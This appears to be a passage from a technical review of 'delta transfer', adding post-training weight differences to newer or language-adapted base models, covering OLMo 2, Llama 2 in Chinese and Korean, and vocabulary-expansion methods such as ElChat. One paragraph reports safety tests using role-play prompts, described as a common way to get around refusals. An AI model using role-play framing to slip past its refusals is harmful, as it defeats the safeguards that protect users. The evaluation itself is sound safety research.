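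*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) leaves open the question of when a delta will transfer, but suggests comparing the directions of the two models' deltas. Its evidence is only a correlation. Still, the idea suits the OLMo experiment, because Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the same fine-tuning changes two versions of a model in about the same way. They have all five deltas and could test this directly. A poor match wouldn't prove that transfer will fail, though, as the diffusion experiments showed.

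### A full assistant's delta on the same run

A delta made from maths problems says little about chat, and nothing about refusals. Lin and colleagues did also add the delta from the official OLMo 2 assistant's full post-training to earlier checkpoints. It behaves quite differently from the maths delta:

| Base | IFEval, without delta | IFEval, with delta | GSM8K, without delta | GSM8K, with delta |
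|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished OLMo 2 base | 23.0 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 85.3 |
| 7,000 steps into the second stage | 16.1 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 82.8 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 15.7 | 68.3 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| A much earlier checkpoint | 12.2 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

On IFEval, the delta adds 52.6 points both to its own base and to checkpoint 3. The change of data mix that made the later maths deltas useless to checkpoint 3 apparently didn't reduce this delta's gain in instruction following. A plausible reason is that the second stage taught the base a lot of maths but hardly any of what IFEval tests, so post-training had to add the same instruction-following ability before and after the change.

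Maths transfers less completely. The assistant's delta adds 15.8 points to checkpoint 3's GSM8K score, close to the 18.1 it adds to its own base, but the resulting 40.2% is 20 points below what checkpoint 3 reaches after the narrow maths fine-tuning. The delta evidently relies on maths ability that the finished base already has.

The last row is the clearest evidence that a base model needs some minimum ability. Without the delta, that checkpoint scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. With the delta, it scored 1.4%, presumably because it stopped giving answers the grading program could parse. But this checkpoint is also the furthest from the finished model, so distance could be part of the cause.

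Lin and colleagues did not fine-tune these checkpoints afresh with the full recipe, so retention is unknown. They also ran no safety tests, though these would be easy to add. Walsh and colleagues report that the official assistant scored 93.3% on a set of safety tests, and anyone could run the same tests on checkpoint 3 with the delta added.

### Fine-tuning after the transfer

A developer who can afford some training doesn't have to accept the transferred model as it is. Lin and colleagues took each of the twenty transferred maths models and repeated the usual fine-tuning on it. These are the GSM8K scores at checkpoint 5:

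| Delta added to checkpoint 5 | Before further fine-tuning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| From 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| From 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| From 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| From 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

After further training, the two transfers that had failed badly recover completely and end up 3 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, while the transfer that started best gains almost nothing and finishes last of the four. The same recovery happens at checkpoint 4, where the deltas from checkpoints 1 and 2 rise from below 28% to 77.8% and 78.6%. A delta's initial fit seems to matter very little if training follows, so a developer with several old deltas wouldn't need to find the best one.

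All twenty models beat fresh fine-tuning on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and seventeen also beat it on MATH500. Their training curves rose faster too, so a developer could stop training earlier.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a model that starts with a transferred delta has had two rounds of training on the same problems, one stored in the delta and one on the new base, while the model it is compared with has had only one. Fine-tuning checkpoint 5 for 60,000 steps instead of 30,000 would show whether the old delta contributes anything beyond extra training. Even if it doesn't, starting from the delta has a practical advantage for a developer who already has it, because the first round is already done.

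Lin and colleagues checked whether starting from a delta harms performance on other tasks. Checkpoint 5 with checkpoint 4's delta scored close to ordinary fine-tuning: 28.2% against 26.2% on hard science questions, 46.4% against 48.5% on maths problems with tables, and 82.1% against 81.8% on another set of school problems. These tasks all have correct answers, so they don't test whether further training would also repair a damaged habit of refusing harmful requests, and fine-tuning on maths alone gives no reason to expect that it would.

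### Carrying the delta from version to version

The same idea extends to a series of releases. In Lin and colleagues' iterative scheme, the developer fine-tunes the first base as usual and saves the delta. When the next base arrives, the developer adds the saved delta, fine-tunes the result, and subtracts the new base's weights to get an updated delta for the following release. If Bᵢ is the i-th base and Aᵢ the model fine-tuned from it, each round is

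Aᵢ = fine-tune(Bᵢ + Aᵢ₋₁ − Bᵢ₋₁)

Each delta therefore carries the effects of all the earlier rounds. Lin and colleagues compared this with a direct version, which uses only a delta made by fine-tuning the previous base from scratch. The GSM8K scores are:

| Method | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fine-tuning | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Direct recycling, then fine-tuning | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
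| Iterative recycling, then fine-tuning | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

At checkpoint 3, the iterative version, which accumulates the deltas, scores 4.3 points higher than the direct version. At checkpoints 4 and 5, the two are within 0.3 points, too small a gap to distinguish them. The iterative model at checkpoint 3 has had three rounds of training on the same maths problems and the direct model two, so the extra training could again explain the difference. After the second stage, the base has already been trained on a lot of similar maths, so more training on these problems adds less.

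## New languages: Llama 2 in Traditional Chinese and Korean

A maths answer is right or wrong in any language, so the OLMo 2 experiments could not reveal whether an assistant that understands a question in Chinese replies in English, a fault that matters a great deal to users. Huang and colleagues found this problem in the study that introduced the method. The English chat delta made their Chinese models better at conversation and much safer, but only about a fifth of one model's replies to safety prompts were in Chinese.

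### The Traditional Chinese model

Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia, government reports and academic abstracts. They then added the full delta from Meta's Llama 2 chat model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the drifted base on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation examples. Adding the delta to this fine-tuned model gave a third model, B + d + f + δ, where f is the change from Chinese fine-tuning. For a fourth, they put Meta's chat model through the Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning directly, without adding the delta.

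GPT-4 scored the chat answers out of 10, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The last three columns give the percentage of unsafe replies, and the average covers all seven safety categories.

| Version | Chat score | Chat score, system prompt | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Unsafe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted base plus delta | 7.03 | 6.04 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
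| Drifted base, fine-tuned in Chinese | 6.13 | 5.50 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned in Chinese, plus delta | 7.37 | 7.06 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 chat, trained directly | 6.46 | 5.89 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The delta beats Chinese fine-tuning on chat, and the two together do better than either alone. Its safety advantage over fine-tuning comes from four of the seven categories: insults, unfairness, crime and privacy. In the other three it does slightly worse, most clearly on physical harm, where 5.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 1.5% after fine-tuning.

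Retention can't be calculated from these numbers, because the Chinese fine-tuning was much smaller than Meta's post-training and included no preference training. But the comparison shows that the weight difference from earlier English post-training can help more than fine-tuning on 80,000 new examples in the target language.

In a separate test that does include the drifted base, Huang and colleagues had the models continue about 2,200 passages that were chosen to draw out offensive text and translated into Chinese. The base wrote toxic continuations 8% of the time, the fine-tuned model 4% and the transferred model 1%. (The paper labels these figures 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 percent, but 0.01% of 2,200 replies is less than one reply, so they must be fractions.) On the English originals, adding the delta lowered the rate from 15% to 2%.

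The delta was less protective when a prompt asked the model to play a role, a common way to get around refusals. Of 1,000 such prompts, the transferred model gave unsafe answers to 23.0%, the fine-tuned model to 46.6%, and the combination to 32.1%. Adding Chinese fine-tuning to the delta therefore made the model less safe on these prompts, although it had helped with ordinary harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues also checked for forgetting, using a 7-billion-weight version trained on different data. On English chat questions, the transferred model scored 7.04, not far below the original assistant's 7.91, while the model fine-tuned in Chinese scored 1.64. This low score suggests that the fine-tuned model was answering in Chinese, though the paper does not report which language it used. The evidence that the delta preserves knowledge is weaker. The three models compared scored between 25.9%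 and 27.3% on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, barely above guessing, so the exam could hardly have shown a loss of knowledge.

### Korean and other combinations

For Korean, Huang and colleagues used a public 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that another developer had already trained on Korean text. With the delta it scored 6.08 for chat, while a version that someone had fine-tuned in Korean scored 4.15. Those are the only Korean scores in the final paper. Huang and colleagues gave more in their first version:

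| Korean model | No system prompt | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plus delta | 6.08 | 5.56 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.15 | 5.96 |
| Fine-tuned, plus delta | 6.22 | 8.11 |

In Korean, the delta outperforms fine-tuning without a system prompt, but fine-tuning does better with one. The fine-tuned model's score may depend so much on the prompt format because the model learned a different template from Llama's. Combining fine-tuning with the delta gives the highest score in both conditions.

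Deltas from two other community assistants built on Llama 2, Tülu 2 and Xwin, worked about as well on the Traditional Chinese base, with chat scores of 6.85 and 7.28. The method also worked on Breeze, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on Traditional Chinese. Breeze has a different vocabulary from Mistral, so Huang and colleagues left out the layers that hold one entry per token and added the rest of Mistral's delta at half strength. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own assistant.

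### Replies in the wrong language

Huang and colleagues ran language-detection software on the replies. The Traditional Chinese model with the delta answered 92.5% of chat questions in Chinese but only 62.6% of safety prompts. After Chinese fine-tuning, with or without the delta, the model answered close to 100% of both in Chinese. The Korean model with the delta answered every chat question in Korean, though nobody tested it on safety prompts.

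The problem was far worse on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a model from another team, for which Huang and colleagues also tried adding half of the delta. All columns except the chat score are percentages:

| Version of Chinese-LLaMA | Chat score | Chinese replies, chat | Chinese replies, safety | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base plus full delta | 7.07 | 65.0 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
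| Base plus half delta | 4.61 | 100 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned in Chinese | 7.58 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned, plus full delta | 7.86 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned, plus half delta | 7.89 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

On both Chinese models, the delta causes more English replies to safety prompts than to ordinary questions, probably because Meta's post-training taught refusals mainly through English examples. The model would have learned to refuse and to open in English together, and a reply that begins "I cannot" tends to continue in English. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the Traditional Chinese model was asked in Chinese how people obtain drugs and refused in English. The same model refused in Chinese when asked to help steal bank passwords, so it can refuse without switching to English.

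Halving the delta fixes the language problem but makes nearly everything else much worse. Unsafe replies to insult prompts rise from 5 to 95 out of 200, and the chat score drops by 2.46 points. RE-Adapt's half-strength setting could carry the same risk, but it was tested only on factual questions.

### Why one coefficient could not fix both

Lowering the scaling coefficient α weakens the habit of refusing and the habit of answering in English together. A simple model shows when this leaves no good setting. Suppose the delta pushes replies towards English with strength e and towards refusing with strength r, both multiplied by α. Suppose also that the base's pull towards Chinese has strength c, and that a refusal needs a push of at least h. A harmful request gets a refusal in Chinese only if

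αr > h and αe < c, or in other words h ÷ r < α < c ÷ e

If h ÷ r is larger than c ÷ e, no value of α satisfies both conditions. At α = 0.5, the model responds in Chinese but often fails to refuse, and at α = 1 it refuses but in English.

Chinese fine-tuning widens the range. It raises c because the model has now been trained to answer in Chinese, and it lowers h because the model already refuses many harmful requests without the delta. Half the delta was then enough to reduce the fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA's rate of unsafe replies from 1.7% to 0.4% without bringing back any English.

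The full delta still caused the fine-tuned model to give more than half of its safety replies in a language other than Chinese, so the delta still had to be scaled for this model. The Traditional Chinese model no longer needed scaling after fine-tuning, since all of its safety replies were in Chinese even with the full delta.

Huang and colleagues tried only two strengths, 0.5 and 1, and neither worked on the unfinetuned base. A coefficient of 0.7 or 0.8 might have kept most of the refusals and most of the replies in Chinese, because real replies don't depend on two sharp thresholds.

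### What the safety scores miss

The instructions for judging safety told GPT-3.5 to check whether the reply was safe and appropriate for the scenario, and did not mention language. A refusal in English therefore counted as a full success, even for a user who reads only Chinese. The chat judge's instructions did include the use of the target language, but the version of Chinese-LLaMA that answered only 65% of questions in Chinese still scored 7.07, so the penalty can't have been severe.

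If the safety and language percentages describe the same 1,400 replies, the published figures give rough limits on the share that were both safe and in Chinese. For Chinese-LLaMA, that share is at most 20.9% with the full delta and at least 83.7% with half the delta. The half-delta version therefore gives safe answers in Chinese more often, although it looks dangerous on safety alone. For the Traditional Chinese model, the share is at most 62.6% with the delta and at least 78.5% with fine-tuning, which reverses the order in the safety table.

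This measure is harsh because it treats an English refusal as no better than advice on committing a crime, though for most purposes the refusal is a much smaller failure. But a developer who sees only "0.7% unsafe" wouldn't know that four in five replies were in the wrong language.

Chinese-LLaMA with the full delta also seems safer than the half-strength version when it answers in Chinese. It gave about 10 unsafe replies in all, and roughly 293 of its replies were in Chinese. Even if all the unsafe replies were in Chinese, the unsafe rate among Chinese replies would be 3.4%, far below the half-strength version's 16.2%. This comparison makes the full delta look better than it is if the model switched to English mainly on the hardest prompts, which seems quite possible. Publishing separate safety rates for each reply language would settle how safe the Chinese replies are.

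### Which Llama Chinese-LLaMA came from

The name "Chinese-LLaMA 13B" leaves it unclear which base model the most striking results above concern. Huang and colleagues describe the model as a continuation of Llama 2 and cite *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023). But the 13-billion-weight model of that name in that paper started from the original LLaMA. Cui and colleagues added about 18,000 entries to its vocabulary, then trained it with adapters on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. The Llama 2 successor is called *Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B*, according to its model card from Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca-2.

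If Huang and colleagues used the older model, they added a Llama 2 delta to a descendant of a different base. Assuming Meta pretrained Llama 2 from scratch, the delta should have had little or no effect, for the reasons that apply to Qwen 2 and 2.5. Instead it produced a chat score of 7.07, almost the same as on the Traditional Chinese model, and its effect grew as its strength increased. Judging from these results, they probably used the Llama 2 successor and shortened its name, but the paper's own citation suggests they used the older model.

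Both models have larger vocabularies than Llama 2, so the token layers of the delta and the base don't match. Huang and colleagues explain how they handled this for Breeze but not for Chinese-LLaMA. The language failure on Chinese-LLaMA may therefore be partly due to the mismatch, as well as to the delta's tendency to produce English. The Traditional Chinese model is cleaner evidence that a delta can change the reply language, although its figure of 62.6% is less dramatic.

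### Reasoning deltas in Japanese

Since 2025, researchers have tried the same transfer with deltas that teach a model to reason at length. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, took the change between a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and s1-32B, which had learned from written chains of reasoning. They added it to EZO, a Japanese model of the same architecture, at four strengths. The table counts correct answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, in Japanese translation and in the original English:

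| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO, no delta | 4 | 7 |
| Coefficient 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| Coefficient 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Coefficient 0.75 | 10 | 15 |
| Coefficient 1 | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B, the source of the delta | 9 | 14 |

Here, using more of the delta gives equal or better results in both languages. The transferred model scores slightly higher than s1-32B, but a lead of one or two problems in a single run is too small to show a real difference.

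The grading makes the gains hard to trust in detail. Oguchi and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which they describe as a temporary solution. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a long chain of reasoning contains many numbers, so a model that has learned to write more is more likely to include the right answer by accident. That would favour the models with more of the delta.

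EZO was also already an assistant that could follow instructions, so adding reasoning to it provides little evidence about restoring a drifted base. Oguchi and colleagues also don't report which language the models reasoned in. A model could answer a Japanese question by reasoning in English and still get full marks if the final number was right.

For *QwQ Bakeneko 32B*, released in March 2025, the Japanese company rinna started instead from a Qwen 2.5 base trained further on Japanese, then added the delta of the reasoning model QwQ. This merge was the first of several stages, and preference training followed.

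### What developers do now

Three technical reports from 2026 show how developers of models for smaller languages use an existing assistant model. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B to Estonian, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two Qwen 3 models to Cantonese. *Soro* (2026) describes two Tajik models that draw on the Gemma 3 assistants.

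| Language | Continued pretraining | How much of the old delta | Fresh post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 47.9 billion tokens, including English, code and maths | Half, leaving out the embedding layer | Supervised and preference training, before the delta |
| Cantonese | 784 million tokens, repeated nearly three times | All of it | Supervised, preference and reinforcement training, after the delta |
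| Tajik | 1.9 billion tokens | A weighted average with the old assistant | Supervised training on 40,000 examples, before the merge |

All three teams also did fresh post-training, whereas GAIA relied on the delta to restore instruction following in Portuguese. The Tajik merge is a blend like ChipAlign's, so it also loses some of the new language training.

The Estonian recipe is the one that worked best on Chinese-LLaMA: fine-tune in the new language, then add half of the delta. Dorkin and colleagues found that 0.5 gave the best results, and they publish scores with and without it for the Llama model:

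| Test | Original Llama 3.1 assistant | Estonian model before the delta | With half the delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Estonian | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| IFEval, English | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

Adding half of the delta still helps after 47.9 billion tokens of continued pretraining and a full round of new post-training on 766,000 examples. It restores English instruction following and arithmetic, and it raises the Estonian IFEval score by almost 10 points, even though the assistant it came from is poor at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that the delta encodes instruction-following behavior that doesn't depend on language. But adding the delta restores none of the original assistant's lead of about 16 points on TruthfulQA.

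Seventy-four Estonian speakers who compared the models' answers in 80 two-turn conversations also significantly preferred the model with the delta on every quality they rated, including fluency and grammar. This is good evidence against a widespread slide into English at this strength. On a public site where visitors could ask anything, the difference between the models was small, with ratings of 1384 and 1376.

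The Cantonese project is more informative about language, because the wrong language appeared in the reasoning the models write before answering. With the full delta, the 8-billion-weight model scored about two points above Qwen's official assistant on a set of mostly Hong Kong and Cantonese tests. But it reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as the official assistant did, and mixed up two words that the simplified script writes with the same character. The 30-billion-weight model scored 1.9 points below the assistant that supplied its delta. It began its reasoning in Cantonese, then shifted to the formal wording of written Mandarin.

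All the scored questions were multiple-choice, so none of this affected the results. Cheng and colleagues found it by reading the replies. They concluded that the donor assistant largely determines the language of the reasoning, which fits the Chinese-LLaMA results and explains why 784 million tokens of new text didn't change the language.

Qwen 3's reasoning transferred well, but in the diffusion experiments a reasoning delta from the same 8-billion-weight model recovered only a small part of the gain. The Cantonese base had drifted much less, and its exam was easier than competition mathematics, so either could explain the difference.

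Supervised training to change the language of the reasoning lowered the smaller model's average score by 20.5 points and the larger model's by 12.5. The training used about 75,000 examples, including many translated and rather short chains of reasoning. Afterward, the smaller model often stopped reasoning altogether, and the larger one got stuck repeating itself. Preference training recovered some of the lost points.

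Reinforcement learning finally worked when the reward was multiplied by a score for language and script, so that a correct answer in the wrong writing system earned nothing. The larger model then reasoned in Cantonese and ended at 73.2%, 1.2 points below its score with the delta alone. The three stages took almost 1,500 GPU-hours for that model, while adding the delta had needed no training.

A reply can also be only partly in the wrong language. *Typhoon 2* (2024), a report on Thai models, describes merging a fine-tuned 70-billion-weight model with Meta's Llama 3.3 assistant. The merged model tended to switch between languages and sometimes wrote gibberish, so the developers read its replies as well as scoring them. Software that assigns one language to each reply, as in the 2023 experiments, could miss a switch partway through.

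Instruction following doesn't always survive in smaller European languages either. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) added Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish to existing assistants by merging in the weights of base models specialised in those languages. The assistants gained the languages, but their instruction following remained partly sensitive to the merge.

The method has spread faster than evidence on whether it preserves refusals. *BYOL* (2026), which merges language specialists with a multilingual assistant, presents the merge as a way to keep the assistant's safety behaviour without further alignment training. Dorkin and colleagues, however, did no safety tests in Estonian, and they warn users not to assume that their models inherit the original assistant's safety.

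## New languages with a new vocabulary: the ElChat comparison

Breeze and Chinese-LLaMA had larger vocabularies than the assistants whose deltas they received. Developers add tokens because a tokenizer built mainly from English text splits other scripts into many small pieces. A model writes one token at a time, so more pieces make its replies slower and more expensive. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amharic takes 3.48 times as many steps with Qwen 2.5's original vocabulary as with an expanded one, although the original already has 152,000 entries.

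A developer can add tokens to the old vocabulary (vocabulary expansion) or replace it. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) favours expansion because it helps the model retain its original languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that replacement works less well for languages with little text.

### Token tables that no longer match

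A model stores two tables with one row per token. The input table (the embeddings) turns each token into a list of numbers for the first layer, and the output table scores each token as a candidate for the next one. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. If a developer adds 10,000 for Tamil, the drifted base's tables grow to about 138,000 rows, but the delta's tables still have about 128,000, so the delta has no values to add to the new rows.

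The layers between the embedding and output tables keep their shape, so a developer can add the delta to them as before. In the tables, the developer can leave the delta out, as Huang and colleagues did for Breeze, or add it only to the old rows. If the whole vocabulary was replaced, the developer also has to match rows by token, because the same row number may now belong to a different token.

The choice could matter most for the chat template's turn markers. Ordinary text doesn't contain them, so their rows probably get most of their meaning from post-training. If the developer leaves out the tables' part of the delta, the post-trained layers have to work with a base model's rows for these markers. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't say how they treated the tables or the markers when they added a delta, so their results could understate what a delta can do.

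Tikhomirov and Chernyshev (2024), in *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation*, measured how much mismatched token tables alone lower an assistant's scores. They expanded Llama 3 8B's vocabulary for Russian, trained only the token tables on the base, and moved these into the otherwise unchanged assistant. Its average on their tests fell from 61.0% to 59.2%. They then estimated how post-training would have changed the new tables, by fitting a linear map from the base's rows to the assistant's. This correction raised the average by only half a point, to 59.7%. Replacing the whole vocabulary lowered the average further, to 57.0% for the same type of tokenizer, even after correction. The tests covered comprehension, summarisation and copying text, but not open-ended chat or refusals.

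### Two routes to an assistant

Yamaguchi and colleagues worked with seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the comparison on Qwen 3 14B in three of the languages. They added 10,000 tokens to each model's vocabulary and set each new token's row to the average of the rows for the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into. They then trained on 500 million tokens of web text in the new language, changing only the token tables and the first two and last two layers.

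The delta route does this to the base model and then adds the chat delta. ElChat, the other route, from Yamaguchi and colleagues, does it to the finished assistant. Training the assistant directly weakened instruction following in the news experiment, so ElChat adds two repairs. It blends the trained layers with the original assistant's, using 30% of the original in the outermost layers and 50% in the next ones. It then copies the original rows for the turn markers back into both tables. ElChat needs no base model, so it can be used on assistants such as Phi-4, whose developer has not released one.

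The middle layers don't change during the new training, so adding the full delta makes them identical to the original assistant's on both routes. Any loss on either route must come from the token tables or the four outer layers.

These scores are averages over the seven languages. MT-Bench is a chat test that another model scores out of 5. Translation and summarisation are scored out of 100 for overlap with a reference text. The other scores are percentages.

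| Test | Qwen 2.5, original | Qwen 2.5, delta route | Qwen 2.5, ElChat | Llama 3.1, original | Llama 3.1, delta route | Llama 3.1, ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, English | 70 | 39 | 54 | 73 | 38 | 47 |
| GSM8K, English | 70 | 50 | 70 | 84 | 33 | 58 |
| MT-Bench, English | 4.19 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 3.93 | 3.04 | 2.92 |
| MMLU, English | 73 | 69 | 71 | 67 | 49 | 60 |
| Translation into English | 38 | 33 | 45 | 48 | 34 | 30 |
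| Translation into the new language | 19 | 34 | 39 | 27 | 39 | 36 |
| Summarisation, new language | 22 | 33 | 32 | 22 | 33 | 33 |
| Reading comprehension, new language | 50 | 75 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 59 |
| TruthfulQA, new language | 36 | 56 | 56 | 36 | 25 | 37 |
| ToxiGen, new language | 9 | 22 | 16 | 9 | 19 | 15 |
| ImplicitHate, new language | 9 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 16 | 13 |

### Where each route wins

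Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ElChat is better than the delta route at English, chat and instruction following, and competitive with it in the new language and on safety. The evidence is most consistent for IFEval and GSM8K, where ElChat scores higher in every language on all three models. ElChat still loses 16 points on IFEval with Qwen 2.5 and 26 with Llama.

ElChat's advantage in chat depends on the model. With Llama, the delta route scores higher than ElChat on MT-Bench in six of the seven languages. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, for three languages. The original Qwen 2.5 assistant wins 31% of these comparisons, the ElChat versions about 17% and the delta versions about 2%. The original Llama assistant wins 34%, but the adapted versions from both routes win only 2 to 3%, so ElChat preserved little of Llama's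 open-ended chat ability.

ElChat also wins eight of the ten average scores on other English tasks, but loses on translation into English with Llama. It wins that test easily with Qwen 2.5, where 95% of the tokens in its translations came from the original vocabulary, compared with at most 71% on the delta route. The delta models apparently wrote part of their output in the wrong language instead of English, whereas the Chinese models had the opposite problem and refused in English.

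In the new languages, the delta route is better at reading comprehension with Qwen 2.5 but fails with Llama, where adding the delta lowers the drifted base's accuracy from 61% to 47%. The Llama base's English MMLU score also falls, from 65% to 55% after the new training and then to 49% after the delta, although the delta had raised the original base's score by 2 points. ElChat avoids the worst of these drops, but its reading scores in Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu are still below the original Llama assistant's.

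For arithmetic in Bengali and Telugu, ElChat scores higher than the delta route in three of the four comparisons on the two older models. The exception is Bengali with Qwen 2.5, where the delta route scores 60% and ElChat 46%.

### Safety tests without refusals

On the two hate-speech tests, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, the delta route beats ElChat in every language on all three models, apart from one tie. ElChat's advantage on TruthfulQA comes entirely from Llama, and the Llama scores are erratic. An assistant given the same training without new tokens scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil but 94% in Sinhala. Scores that extreme probably reflect how the model chose among answer options rather than its truthfulness.

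The hate-speech tests provide little evidence about refusals either, because they compare the probabilities the model assigns to harmless and harmful sentences and don't include requests it could refuse. The original assistants have the lowest average scores in the table despite their safety training, and training them on web text in the new language raises those scores. Familiarity with the language may therefore explain much of the improvement. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test whether either route preserved refusals.

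### Tokens, layers or chat markers

Yamaguchi and colleagues removed ElChat's repairs one at a time on Llama, and also trained the assistant on the same text without adding tokens. The scores are again averages in percent:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 73 | 84 | 67 |
| Trained directly, old vocabulary | 30 | 49 | 49 |
| Trained directly, new tokens, no repair | 34 | 33 | 53 |
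| New tokens, turn markers restored | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| New tokens, layers blended | 39 | 37 | 60 |
| New tokens, both repairs (ElChat) | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| Delta route | 38 | 33 | 49 |

Most of the loss in instruction following happens without any new tokens, since training with the old vocabulary already lowers IFEval from 73% to 30%. New tokens do hurt arithmetic, lowering GSM8K scores by 15 to 16 points on all three models compared with training without them.

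One possible reason is that the new output rows compete with the old ones for every word the model writes, even in English. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers took a precaution against this by first training only the new rows, on about 3 billion tokens, and keeping a tenth of that text in English to preserve the competition between old and new rows.

Adding vocabulary rows need not damage a model if all other weights stay fixed. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) reports no rise in loss on English Wikipedia text after training only the rows for invented words. That test would not detect damage to chat ability. Still, its result and the small loss in the Russian experiment suggest that changing existing weights does more harm than adding new ones.

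The turn markers and the layers have to match. Restoring the markers alone adds nothing to IFEval and 7 points to GSM8K, and blending the layers alone adds 5 points to IFEval and 4 to GSM8K. Doing both adds 13 and 25 points. Restoring the markers alone also lowers MMLU from 53% to 44%, so the original markers can do harm when the layers around them have changed. Blending alone recovers the MMLU score, so the MMLU loss comes at least partly from drift in the outer layers. The markers probably matter more for chat, because training on web text would train the output table to stop predicting them, including the one that ends a reply.

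The table also suggests that ElChat's lead on the older models comes from its repairs rather than from starting with the assistant. Without the repairs, direct training scores 34% on IFEval and 33% on GSM8K, no better than the delta route's 38% and 33%. On Qwen 2.5, the two unrepaired routes score within about a point of each other on both tests. A developer could give the delta route the same repairs by blending its outer layers with the original assistant's and copying in the markers. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not try this, so they compared a repaired method with an unrepaired one.

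With Qwen 3, however, starting from the assistant does seem to help. Its delta raises the drifted base's IFEval score only from 27% to 30%, averaged over three languages, while direct training without repairs keeps 55% and ElChat 60%.

The Qwen 3 results also show that new tokens can hurt performance in a language the model already supports. On a general-knowledge test in Bengali, which Qwen 3 officially supports, the original assistant scores 58%. Training with the old vocabulary leaves it at 57%, but with new tokens both routes end at about 40%. In Amharic, which Qwen 3 does not officially support, the score rises from 37% to 49% with the old vocabulary and to just over 50% with the new one. The model had presumably learned Bengali well through its old tokens, and 500 million tokens of text were not enough for it to learn to use the new ones equally well.

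In return, both routes speed up text generation in the new languages. On the two older models, the resulting assistants are on average two to six times as fast as the originals, while training with the old vocabulary gives no speedup. Neither route has been compared with fresh post-training, so retention is unknown.

### Protecting the assistant during training

The same group later argued that repairs after training, including ElChat's, largely fail to prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) instead froze the assistant's most important weights before training. To find them, they ran 500 instruction examples through the model and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its inputs. They then added up the scores in each column of a weight matrix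 (all the weights that act on one input) and froze the top-scoring half of the columns.

They tested this on OLMo 2 assistants with 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. These are the averages for the 7-billion-weight model, in percent:

| Test | Original assistant | All weights trained | Important columns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, English | 67.5 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
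| GSM8K, English | 79.6 | 60.8 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval, English | 32.6 | 10.4 | 27.0 |
| Tülu 3 safety tests, English | 85.1 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| Reading comprehension, new language | 33.4 | 39.3 | 40.3 |

Freezing preserves nearly all of the instruction following and safety without reducing what the model learns about reading the new language. Choosing the right columns matters, because freezing a random half gives only 60.8% on IFEval. The token tables could change throughout, which is further evidence that most of the damage to instruction following comes from the layers.

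This experiment added no new tokens and did not include ElChat, so it does not show that freezing would beat ElChat's repairs when the vocabulary changes. It also started from assistants rather than base models. Freezing the same columns in a base model during its language training would keep the weights that matter most for the assistant from changing, and a post-training delta added afterwards might then fit better, but the group did not test this.

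## Small adapters on updated models: which parts of the network moved

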